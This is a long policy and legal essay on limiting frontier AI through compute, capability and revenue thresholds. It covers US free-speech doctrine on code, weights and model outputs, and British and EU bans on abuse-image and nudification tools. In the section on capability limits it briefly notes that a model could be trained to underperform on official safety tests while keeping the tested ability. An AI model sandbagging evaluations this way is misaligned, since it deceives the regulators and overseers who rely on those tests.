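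The AI Act tries to account for distillation by counting the computation used to generate synthetic training data. It does not mention the much larger amount used to train the teacher model, which may belong to another company. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 extended to models distilled from a frontier model if their computation cost more than $5 million.

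The other technique is to use more computation when running the model. A user can let it reason for longer, have it try a problem a hundred times and keep the best answer, or set several copies to work together. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability which needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ if the model can work on each question for longer. These figures are illustrative and nobody has measured them, but it is undisputed that using more computation to run a model can reduce the training needed for a given ability.

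Ansari finds that existing compute thresholds do not cover the computation used to run a model. Extending them would be hard, because a developer cannot know before training how much computation a future customer will use on a question. A limit in FLOP/s, like those in Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals, works better here because it applies to a cluster whatever its chips are calculating.

### What small models can already do

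Puri (2026), a researcher at RAND, asks in *Small models, big threats* how much harm someone could do with models far below any of these limits. Puri first collected test results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to average 35% on six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year.

The study then took four real schemes and estimated what it would take to repeat them with models of under 30 billion parameters:

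- a 2015 email fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti more than $46 million, which Puri models as about ten messages to each of 1,000 employees;
- a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 messages around the Brexit referendum;
- the production of some 100,000 fake nude images;
- a phone scam using a cloned voice that answers within a second or two.

Puri measured how much computation a V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, needed to generate each kind of text, image and sound. The simulations varied the size of the model, the length of the messages and other details, and Puri widened the resulting ranges tenfold in both directions to allow for anything the method missed. Most of each range fell within the capacity of a single V100 or a high-end Apple desktop chip. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would have been enough for every scheme, even at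 the top of its range.

A limit low enough to catch the harmful schemes would also catch ordinary work, according to Puri's estimates. They cover five ordinary jobs, including a day of call-centre transcription, the prediction of 559 protein structures and the training of a system that recommends advertisements. Puri concludes that each job needs more computation than any of the harmful schemes.

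That claim is too strong. At two FLOP per parameter for each token, generating 65,000 posts of 75 tokens each with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. This is far more than the 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ that Puri gives for the call centre, but less than the 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ for the protein study or the 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ for the advertising system. These figures still support a weaker form of the main conclusion, that any limit low enough to stop the fake accounts would also stop a good deal of ordinary science and business.

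A training threshold would not apply to these schemes, since the people behind them would only be running models that someone else had trained. Puri concedes that models this small are not fully proven to be good enough to carry out the schemes. The study is a good reason not to expect compute limits to reduce fraud or fake images. It offers much less evidence about large-scale hacking or engineered pandemics, the dangers that supporters of training limits usually have in mind, although Puri warns that designing a pathogen might take little computation.

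### American limits on computer speed in the 1990s

The United States has tried to set a legal threshold for computing power before. During and after the Cold War, exporters needed a licence to sell fast computers to many countries, because they could help design nuclear weapons or break codes. The rules measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

In 1991 a machine counted as a supercomputer at 195 MTOPS. The government raised the threshold to 1,500 in 1994. From 1996 it sorted countries into groups, and civilian buyers in a group that included China, Russia and India could buy machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. That limit rose to 12,300 in 1999, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in 2002.

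Officials had little choice but to raise the limit, because ordinary computers kept reaching it. In 1999 Apple's new Power Mac G4 was fast enough to fall under some of the controls, and the company advertised it with pictures of tanks. Congress had slowed such changes with a 1997 law that required the president to give it 180 days' notice before raising the level at which exporters had to report sales to that group of countries.

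A foreign laboratory could also get around the limit by linking many permitted machines to get the power of a forbidden one. This was partly why Congress's auditors called the system ineffective in December 2000. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure.

Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, who studied the controls for the government in 1995, set out when such a limit makes sense. It has to be higher than the power of machines that are too common to control, and lower than the power that the dangerous uses require. If those common machines are already powerful enough for the dangerous uses, no limit will work.

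I find this the most useful test for AI as well. Judging by Puri's figures, there seems to be no gap for fraud and fake images. There still seems to be one for the most capable models, since very few organisations can carry out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. But the gap keeps narrowing, because better methods reduce the computation needed and cheaper chips make more of it available. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much computation a catastrophically dangerous model would take, so nobody knows how wide the gap is.

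### Limits based on capability

If computation is a poor guide to danger, a law could name the dangerous ability instead. It might cover any model that can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a working attack, or that can guide a novice through making a virus. Such a rule would address people's worries much more directly, and better training methods would not make it obsolete.

Bommasani and colleagues compare a capability limit to the US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products. Any competent laboratory can measure lead and get similar results, but the result of a hacking test depends on which tools the model has, how many attempts it gets and how long it may work. A model that fails with an hour of computation may succeed with a week's worth, and one that passed as harmless may become dangerous months later when somebody writes better software around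 it.

Tests also cover only dangers that someone has thought of, which is the main reason Al Ramiah and colleagues reject them as the trigger for a ban. Puri adds that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on the official tests while keeping the tested ability for later use.

The worst problem for a rule on training, which Belfield raised, is that the weights already exist by the time anyone finds the ability. Developers save copies of the weights during a run, so a law could reduce the delay by requiring tests on those copies, and a regulator could then stop the run before it finishes. These tests would miss abilities that appear only in reinforcement learning after pre-training, or only after customers connect the model to other tools.

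Lawmakers can use general words instead of specific tests, but then developers have to guess what the words mean. Two honest engineers could easily disagree about whether a model poses an "unreasonable risk", the phrase in SB 1047. The definition of "superintelligence" in a ban such as the one in the Sanders-Casar bill has the same problem.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a type of limit that falls between compute and capability. Companies would adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss, and hold back at each one until they are better able to understand and monitor their models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a better model. Unlike a FLOP total, it reflects improvements in methods and data. A developer can also watch it fall during a run and stop at an agreed value.

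Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text and keep that text out of their training data. Pachocki proposed the limit as a commitment for companies to make individually, and it would need much more work before it could be written into law.

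### Limits based on the size of the company

A regulator can check a company's revenue from its accounts, without inspecting its hardware. New York's RAISE Act uses a revenue threshold for its main duties. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from 1 January 2027 developers of large frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53 applies its heaviest duties to developers that exceed both the same revenue figure and its compute threshold.

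A revenue threshold protects start-ups and universities from paperwork they can't afford, which justifies using one in a law that is mostly about paperwork. It is poorly suited to a law about dangerous models, because a company can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it has sold anything. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, in a year when its revenue was reportedly below $50 million.

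Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size for this reason. They give the example of DeepSeek, a small Chinese company whose models were very influential, and note that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were also fairly small by some conventional measures. Any revenue threshold may also cover large companies that are only trying out AI, such as a supermarket chain or car maker whose revenue is many times higher.

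Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest using spending on AI research to decide which companies to regulate, which would largely avoid both problems. This spending is harder to verify than revenue, because accountants would have to decide which salaries and chips count as AI research. The measure would also still miss a small group that cheaply distils or fine-tunes somebody else's model.

### Thresholds as a first filter

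Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these weaknesses, but reply that a threshold only has to be an easy way to pick out a few models for regulators to examine more closely. Bommasani and colleagues say that policymakers should not use training compute alone, and that it may work best as an initial filter. Ansari likewise calls thresholds necessary but insufficient. The AI Act comes close to using compute as an initial filter, because developers can contest the label if their model is above the threshold, and the Commission can also apply it to models below the threshold.

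This is a good defence of a duty to report or to test, but not of a ban. If the filter picks out a harmless model under such a duty, the developer loses some time and money before the tests clear it. Under a ban, the harmless model is never made, so no later test can clear it.

Al Ramiah and colleagues still want compute to trigger a ban. They argue that computation can be counted objectively and early, whereas tests may miss a danger that nobody recognises until it is too late. Someone who thinks one such mistake could be catastrophic will accept the loss of many harmless models to prevent it, but anyone less worried has reason to prefer a licence, which lets the developer make a case. Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals combine the two, requiring a licence from 10²⁵ FLOP and imposing a ban only from 10²⁷ FLOP.

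A filter must also not let too many dangerous models through. Given Kaplan's statement, 10²⁶ FLOP looks too high for that. The European figure is safer for now, though it covers more models that turn out to be harmless.

### Keeping the limit up to date

Experts disagree about whether the limit should rise or fall. According to Ansari, Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU raise its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly. Koopmanschap and Barten say that limits must fall over time.

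The two recommendations fit different purposes. The computation used to train the largest models has grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, according to Ansari, so a law meant to cover only the few leading models has to raise its limit over time to exclude the rest. A law meant to prevent people from obtaining a particular dangerous ability has to lower its limit as that ability comes to require less computation. The statute should state which purpose it serves, because otherwise the officials who revise the limit will have nothing to guide them.

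The procedure for changing the threshold varies. The AI Act lets the Commission amend it without new legislation but provides no formula for doing so. SB 1047 would have given a state agency control of its compute threshold from 2027. Under SB 53, a state department recommends changes each year, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them.

An automatic schedule would be faster and more predictable, but it depends on knowing the rate of progress. A schedule that assumed a sixfold yearly gain would lower a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP to 4.6 × 10²³ after three years, while one that assumed a 1.9-fold gain would lower it to 1.5 × 10²⁵. Only the first would forbid or regulate university projects like Apertus.

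Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise the limit using broad tests of ability. Whenever a model reached a given score with less computation than the previous best, the panel could lower the limit. For example, if the old record took 10²⁶ FLOP and the new one took 2 × 10²⁵, the panel might cut the limit to a fifth. It would have to exclude distilled models, which reach high scores partly because of the computation used to train their teacher models, and counting them would lower the limit much too far. The proposal also includes a large safety margin because the tests are still imprecise.

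Bommasani and colleagues want officials to be able to change the measure as well as the number, as the American government eventually did when it replaced MTOPS. Under the AI Act, a scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a risky model that does not meet any threshold.

Any of these procedures has to be quick. If the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 2.4 during a delay of 180 days, like the one Congress imposed in 1997, before the new limit took effect. But a faster procedure gives developers less warning, and a company could begin a lawful run in March and find it unlawful in June. A statute could avoid this by applying the limit in force on the day each run started, provided that it also stopped developers from extending old runs indefinitely.

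## Checking the law against free-speech protection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech", and the courts hold the states to the same rule. A judge can therefore strike down a limit on AI training even if it would make people safer. A court usually asks, in order, whether the law restricts speech at all, whether it depends on the speech's content, which test therefore applies, and whether the law passes it.

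If a law does not restrict speech, the government needs only a reasonable justification, and nearly every law has one. If it restricts speech without regard to the message, judges apply intermediate scrutiny. The law must then serve an important interest and must not burden much more speech than that interest requires. A law that restricts speech based on its message faces strict scrutiny. The government then needs a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn law, and it usually loses. John Villasenor, an engineer who also teaches law, gives an example in Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* A city may limit the volume of outdoor music, but not of only one genre.

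### The encryption cases

American appeals courts first dealt with software as speech in disputes over encryption. In the 1990s, exporting strong encryption software required a government licence, and posting a program on the internet counted as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the method. Officials told him he needed a licence, and he sued.

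In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority distinguished source code, the text that programmers write and read, from object code, the machine language a computer translates it into. Cryptographers used source code to state their ideas precisely and to let colleagues check them, so the majority treated it as expression. The court struck down the licensing rules because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and provided no proper supervision by a court. The dissenting judge saw encryption source code as a tool for encrypting messages.

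The Ninth Circuit later agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent, though lawyers still cite it.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same rules because he wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Officials had let him export a printed book chapter containing such code but required a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Because code also controls computers, they chose intermediate scrutiny. They sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules passed.

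In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued Eric Corley, who published a hackers' magazine, for posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. They sued under a 1998 copyright law that bans distributing such tools. The Second Circuit accepted that both source code and object code can be speech when one programmer passes them to another. It still upheld the ban under intermediate scrutiny, because the law applied to the program's ability to make a computer unlock a disc, regardless of what it might teach a reader.

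Under these rulings, the same code can both express an idea and perform a function, and the government has more freedom to regulate the function. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) report in *Intentionally Unintentional* that the federal appeals court in Washington, DC upheld the same copyright law on similar grounds in 2022.

A ruling from February 2026 is less favourable to programmers. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes files for 3D-printed guns, challenged a New Jersey law that bans giving residents code that can program a printer to make a firearm, unless the recipients are registered or licensed manufacturers. The Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers New Jersey, agreed that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that it does not cover purely functional code. Whoever challenges a law must show that the use of code it restricts communicates ideas. The court said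 judges should consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and why, and what the code conveys. It borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr to show that the First Amendment does not protect a bank robbery, even if the robbery teaches others how to rob banks.

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files did or communicated, so the court never decided whether gun files are speech. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code automatically or only when there are further signs of expression. *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Court told the state to respond by 26 October, which suggests that at least one justice was interested. For now, an AI developer who sued in New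 Jersey, Pennsylvania or Delaware would have to show what the restricted activity communicates, and to whom.

### Training code and training runs

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models. Engineers write them in readable languages such as Python, discuss them and learn them in university courses, much as cryptographers did with Snuffle. Mark and Scher add that a company may have a weaker claim to protection for its private code than an academic would, because Bernstein's case was partly about academic freedom.

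Even if the code were fully protected as speech, a limit on training might still be lawful. Under such a limit, a researcher could print the training program, teach it and post it online, and would break the law only by running it on too large a scale. The code's protection would matter much more if the government tried to stop people from publishing training methods.

The case for protecting the training run as speech is weaker. According to the Third Circuit's account of *Corley*, a programmer's commands to a computer are never protected, even though they are communication of a sort. A training run consists of an enormous number of such commands, so this is the best precedent for a legislature that wants to limit computation.

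Opponents reply that the government may not get around the First Amendment by restricting the tools people need for speech. At a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), the lawyer Corbin Barthold gave the example of a tax on a newspaper's ink and paper. The Supreme Court struck down such a tax in Minnesota in 1983. The state had exempted the first $100,000 of ink and paper that each publisher used in a year, so a few large newspapers paid almost all of the tax. A compute threshold would likewise apply only to a few large developers.

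A second Supreme Court case suggests how a legislature might avoid this problem. In 1986 the Court let New York close a bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution, and applied no free-speech test, since the law had nothing to do with books. But the justices said they would examine more closely a law that inevitably singled out people engaged in expression. A limit on all computation above a certain scale, including weather forecasts and drug design, would resemble the rule that closed the bookshop, while a limit on language models alone would look more like the ink tax. The broader limit is therefore safer in court, but it would restrict much harmless science.

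### Weights

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, because nobody writes or discusses the billions of numbers individually, and the numbers serve as instructions for a machine, not as communication to people. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper. Architects and engineers exchange ideas through its plans, and its appearance may be expressive, but this does not give its lift shafts and fire exits constitutional protection.

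They also liken weights to object code, and wrongly say that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code in *Bernstein*. The court expressed no opinion on object code because it had no evidence about expressive uses of it, and *Corley* later treated object code as speech between programmers. The comparison may still be apt, but it doesn't show that weights are unprotected.

Paradis reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He regards algorithms as instructions, which the government has fairly wide freedom to regulate, but thinks a language model's weights are "pure speech". He sees the weights as data representing a body of writing that people chose with care. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is expressive,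 and Paradis sees no reason why encoding the collection as numbers should change that.

The legal scholars Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein argued that model weights are rarely anyone's expression, because no human writes them or can read them. Paradis answers that nobody can read the marks on a CD either. That is true, but a CD player plays back a song that somebody recorded, whereas a model produces sentences that its developers never saw or approved. Paradis concedes that models transform their material far more than ordinary compression does, but says that existing law attaches no importance to this.

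His argument is stronger for a model whose makers wanted it to convey a particular outlook than for a general-purpose model that will argue either side of any question. The purpose of sharing the weights would also matter under the Third Circuit's test. When the Apertus team published its weights with a long technical account, other researchers could study and criticise the work, much like the programmers exchanging code in *Corley*. A company that sends a file to a data centre so that customers can use a chatbot is communicating much less. A ban on publishing weights is therefore more likely to face a serious free-speech challenge than a duty to keep them secure.

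### Running a model

Purpose also matters when people run a model. Villasenor points out that writing the software for a driverless car may be partly expressive, but that the calculations that steer the car are not. The same goes for a model that sorts parcels or searches for flaws in software. Someone who uses a model to draft a speech or learn about an election has a much stronger free-speech claim, which depends on whether the outputs are protected as speech. Private use at home raises further questions about privacy and "right to compute" laws.

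### Whether outputs are speech

A chatbot answers in words, which are normally speech. But the First Amendment protects people, and it is unclear whose speech the answer would be.

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib argues that a model's outputs are not the protected speech of the model, its developer, or its user. The model has no constitutional rights. The developer wanted a system that could say practically anything, so most of its answers express ideas the developer never considered, and often ones the developer would reject. Salib compares developers to parents, whose children's remarks are not the parents' own. The user asks a question to get something other than their own thoughts, so the answer is not the user's speech either. A company's speech rights come from the people in it, so a company cannot turn an answer into protected speech if the answer was not any person's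 speech.

Salib still allows some protection. People have an interest in hearing speech from those who lack rights of their own, such as foreigners abroad, and they use models as tools for writing and thinking. Laws that interfere with listening or with such tools would face intermediate scrutiny or a milder test.

Atkinson and colleagues argue that current models do not intend to communicate anything, so their outputs are not speech and users have little or no right to receive them. They say no binding American decision has protected as speech anything made without significant, intentional human involvement. As an example of a speaker without rights, they cite a 1983 case in which an appeals court declined to consider the free-speech rights of a talking cat named Blackie. They limit their argument to general-purpose models and accept that an output may be speech when a developer has directed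 the model to convey something in particular.

*AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, argues from the reader's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it by postcard. The Court based its ruling on the rights of the American addressee. Barthold concludes that a reader's right does not depend on who or what wrote the text.

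Barthold uses *Smith v. California* (1959) to answer the objection that people have a right only to the information that remains available after the government has regulated its source. In that case, the Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for possessing an obscene book. If booksellers were liable for every book in the shop, even those they had not read, they would stock fewer books, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. Barthold thinks heavy duties on AI companies would have the same effect. Barthold also relies on developers' editorial choices, such as which texts to train on and how the model should behave.

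Other scholars who favour protection disagree about whose speech AI outputs are. According to Salib, Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson think that outputs will often be their creators' speech, while Cass Sunstein emphasises the users. Mark and Scher report that Volokh has also noted that the Supreme Court protects access to the words of foreign propagandists and the dead because listeners benefit. Mark and Scher themselves take a middle position, expecting courts to treat text that a person produces with a model as that person's speech, even if the model distorts the message somewhat, but not to recognise the model as a speaker.

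The argument from listeners' rights is the most convincing of these, because it does not require anyone to prove that a machine has intentions or that a company agrees with every answer. But the older cases concerned readers of foreign propagandists and dead philosophers, who were human, so they do not show that the right extends to text with no human author. Mark and Scher make this point by comparison with a falling tree, which does not become a speaker because someone hears it. Unlike the sound of a tree, though, a chatbot's answer about an election can inform a voter, and a government that could freely rewrite such answers would have great power over public debate. Judges will probably want to avoid that result, even if they have to stretch the older cases.

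The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question, and lower courts have given little guidance. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her teenage son killed himself. The company asked for the suit to be dismissed on free-speech grounds, but a federal judge in Florida refused, saying the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

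In a pending suit, OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence against a claim that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan an attack at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In July 2026 xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. Masnick and Gellis, in *strict scrutiny*, a collection of Techdirt posts, condemn the apps but consider the law far too broad. In August a federal court in San Jose ruled that the First Amendment protects blocking speech but not recommending it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticises the decision. If other courts agree, AI developers may find it easier to defend their filters as editorial choices than the answers their models give.

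### Why the status of outputs affects a cap on computation

Villasenor uses a thought experiment to test whether a legislature could avoid this dispute by regulating only computation. In it, the government prohibits training or using AI models above a certain size. Its lawyers would argue that the law restricts calculation, that large models have many uses unconnected with expression, and that any effect on artists and writers is incidental.

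The opponents would reply that people use generative models largely to produce text, pictures, music and video, so expression is one of the main things the cap would limit, and the effect on it is much more than incidental. Villasenor sets out both arguments without choosing between them.

Which test applies depends on how a court classifies the outputs. If they have no connection with anyone's speech rights, the government needs only a reasonable justification for capping training computation. But if users have a right to receive the outputs, or to use models as tools for their own speech, the cap limits the supply of something protected. A court would then probably apply at least intermediate scrutiny, even if the statute mentioned only FLOP. Salib denies that outputs are protected speech, but his position could lead to the same test because he accepts that people have an interest in listening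 and in tools for speech.

### A cap on FLOP and a ban on what models say

Suppose a state is considering two bills. One forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, whatever the model is for. The other forbids anyone to offer a model that advises people against vaccination. Courts would probably treat them as follows:

| | Cap of 10²⁶ FLOP | Ban on advice against vaccination |
|---|---|---|
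| Does it restrict speech? | Disputed, since it restricts a calculation that helps to produce text | Yes, if people have a right to produce or receive the text |
| Does it depend on the message? | No | Yes, and it bans only one side of a debate |
| Which test applies? | Intermediate scrutiny, or only a reasonable justification if no speech is involved | Strict scrutiny |
| Does it pass? | Uncertain under intermediate scrutiny, easily under the milder test | Almost certainly not |

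Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to the cap as well, because he thinks it restricts the creation of pure speech. He compares a limit on model size to a rule about the resolution of pictures or the tone of music. But although music is fully protected, the Supreme Court applied the milder test in 1989 and upheld a New York rule requiring performers in Central Park to use the city's sound engineer, because the city wanted to control noise regardless of what anyone played. A FLOP limit seems closer to a rule about volume than to one about tone, since it applies equally to a model trained on Fox News and one trained on MSNBC.

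The cap could lose this advantage if legislators said they wanted fewer large models because such models spread bad opinions, since courts look at a law's purpose as well as its wording. A legislature should therefore justify a cap by dangers such as break-ins or engineered pathogens, and keep complaints about political bias out of the bill's stated findings.

For the law to pass intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to show that the harms are real and that the law will reduce them "in a direct and material way", in the words of a 1994 Supreme Court decision cited by Atkinson and colleagues. The government could point to the AI break-ins of 2026. The developers would answer that the break-ins did limited damage and that the cap would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

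The state need not choose the least restrictive measure, but it would have to explain why less restrictive ones were not enough. In 2014 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept people 35 feet from the entrances of abortion clinics, because the state had not seriously tried less restrictive measures. A state that had never required developers to isolate and monitor their models might have the same difficulty. How much expression remained possible would also matter. A cap that left people with today's chatbots would be easier to defend than one so low that it ruled out useful language models.

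Judges tend to defer when the government cites national security. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it shut down in the United States, though some 170 million Americans used it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, treated concern about China's access to users' data as unrelated to content, and did not require proof that China had already misused the data. The decision suggests that courts might also defer to Congress if it restricted AI training on national security grounds, but a state legislature could expect less deference.

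The ban on advice against vaccination would be much harder to defend. A court could avoid strict scrutiny only if it accepted Atkinson and colleagues' view in full, and it would then have to accept that a government of the other party could ban advice in favour of vaccination.

A ban on models that explain how to make a dangerous virus more infectious would have a better chance of surviving a free-speech challenge. This ban also depends on content, so Mark and Scher expect a court to apply strict scrutiny if the text counts as speech. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to teach designated terrorist groups how to resolve disputes peacefully, without requiring the government to prove that an attack was imminent. The ban would still need to be defined precisely, because one that covered virology in general would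 restrict far too much.

Safety tests make it harder to distinguish laws that depend on content from laws that do not. A language model mostly produces text, so a regulator that says it is testing for dangerous conduct still has to judge text. Mark and Scher add that training a model to pass such tests can unintentionally change its answers on unrelated subjects. They therefore expect an approval scheme to contain both kinds of rule.

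Duties to publish information raise a separate objection, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Atkinson and colleagues think transparency reports could be challenged on this ground, but note that courts review purely factual business disclosures less strictly. A duty to state how much computation a model used is therefore legally safer than a duty to explain which of its answers are harmful.

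### Licences and prior restraint

Requiring a licence creates an additional problem, because the government decides whether to allow speech before anyone speaks. Lawyers call this a prior restraint, and American judges distrust it more than punishment afterwards. A publisher prosecuted for a book has already put it before the public, but a censor can keep it from appearing at all, even just by delaying a decision.

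*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) set the main conditions. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film without submitting it, though the state agreed that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the procedure was too slow and left it to the exhibitor to challenge a refusal. It held that a censor must either approve a film within a short, fixed time or go to court, where the censor must prove that the film is unprotected and the court must decide promptly.

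Mark and Scher turn this and later cases into four requirements for licensing AI models:

- clear standards for approval and refusal;
- a prompt decision;
- access to a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

If a court considered a model or its outputs speech, it would probably strike down a law that let officials refuse any model with an "unreasonable risk" and take as long as they liked to decide. The encryption rules in *Bernstein* had much the same faults. A statute would be more likely to survive if it listed the dangers that justify refusal, set a deadline of perhaps 60 days, and required the agency to go to court to block the model for longer.

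The regulator may not be able to tell before a 60-day deadline whether a model is dangerous. It would then be under pressure either to approve a model it does not understand or to ask a judge to block it on weak evidence. The regulator could reduce this problem by starting its tests during training, as Mark and Scher's comparison with the stages of drug approval suggests.

Licensing rules that don't depend on content need fewer safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit system for large events in city parks without applying *Freedman*, because officials were managing crowds, not judging messages. Officials still needed adequate standards to guide their decisions, and applicants still had to be able to challenge a refusal in court. A licence that depended only on computation and physical security might be treated the same way, but one that required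 officials to read a model's answers probably would not. Since nobody can predict how a court will classify a training licence, it would be prudent to include the *Freedman* safeguards from the start.

### The European approach

European courts can review a restriction on expression without first choosing a level of scrutiny. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive information, but allows restrictions that have a basis in law, serve a listed aim such as public safety, and are necessary in a democratic society. It also expressly lets states license broadcasters and cinemas, so a licence is less suspect in itself than in the United States. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects scientific research, which would help university teams like the one behind Apertus. Under the Charter, a court would ask whether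 a limit on training serves its purpose, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the burden on researchers and users. A government defending a complete ban would have to explain why the AI Act's existing duties to test models and reduce their risks were not enough. European judges could also treat a university and a large company differently without first deciding whether weights are speech.

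## Forbidding or protecting what people run on their own machines

In April 2026 the British Parliament passed a law that makes it a crime to keep certain AI models, even on a home computer. A year earlier Montana had passed a law that protects almost every lawful use of a computer against restrictions by the state, its counties and its towns. Both laws apply directly to private hardware, and neither mentions FLOP.

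### Britain's ban on abuse-image generators

Under Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, anyone who makes, possesses, supplies or offers to supply a tool for producing sexual images of children, or adapts something into one, faces up to five years in prison. The tool can be a program, an online service or "information in electronic form", so a file of model weights counts.

Making or possessing child sexual abuse images was already a crime in Britain, even if the images were AI-generated. But according to a government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders were fine-tuning ordinary image models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child and selling the resulting models, which no law made illegal. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that traces such material online, had found a web page linking to models of 128 named victims. Once the Act's new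 offence is in force, the police can arrest someone who sells such models even if that person has kept no images.

Prosecutors will identify a model by its purpose, since they must show that somebody made or adapted it to create these images. A compute threshold would be useless here, because fine-tuning an image model on a few hundred pictures takes far less computation than any limit lawmakers have considered.

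The government promises in the factsheet that the offence will not criminalise AI developers. The Act contains no such exemption, but the purpose test should have much the same effect, because a company whose general image model could produce these pictures did not make it for that purpose. A company would risk prosecution if it noticed that some customers wanted such pictures and tuned the model to suit them.

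Accused people have a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the thing was, or if they received it without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Police, intelligence officers and the communications regulator, Ofcom, have their own defences. Safety testers need one too, since running a model may be the only way to learn what it produces. Another part of the Act lets a minister permit organisations to possess these models for testing.

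In late August, the official online text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked section 72 as prospective, meaning that the government had not yet brought it into force. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) had given 29 June 2026 as the date the Act would take effect, which was wrong for this section.

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which took effect on 29 June, makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a "nudification" tool, with a penalty of up to three years in prison. The section does not criminalise possession, and suppliers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent images without consent. It makes sense to treat these tools differently from abuse-image generators, because an adult can agree to such a picture, whereas an abuse-image generator has almost no lawful use.

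### The European ban and private use

A single EU ban covers both kinds of image. It took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It forbids anyone to market, put into service or use an AI system that generates child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Training remains lawful. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban to the AI Act, states that the ban should not stop developers from building the technical ability to generate images.

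Under the final text, published by the Council of the European Union (2026), a supplier breaks the ban if its system is intended to make the forbidden images. A supplier whose system has a different purpose can also break it if users could foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without significant technical modification and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.

That second test matters most for open-weight models. A filter that any user can switch off by deleting a line of code will hardly count as reliable. The preamble lists cleaning the training data among the possible safeguards, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering the data withstood tampering best in their tests on language models. But the preamble accepts that what a developer must do about misuse depends on how it released the system.

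The ban on use applies only to a "deployer" who uses a system to make the forbidden material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system in a personal, non-professional activity. Someone who runs a nudification program at home for private purposes therefore does not break the EU ban, though they may still be breaking national criminal law.

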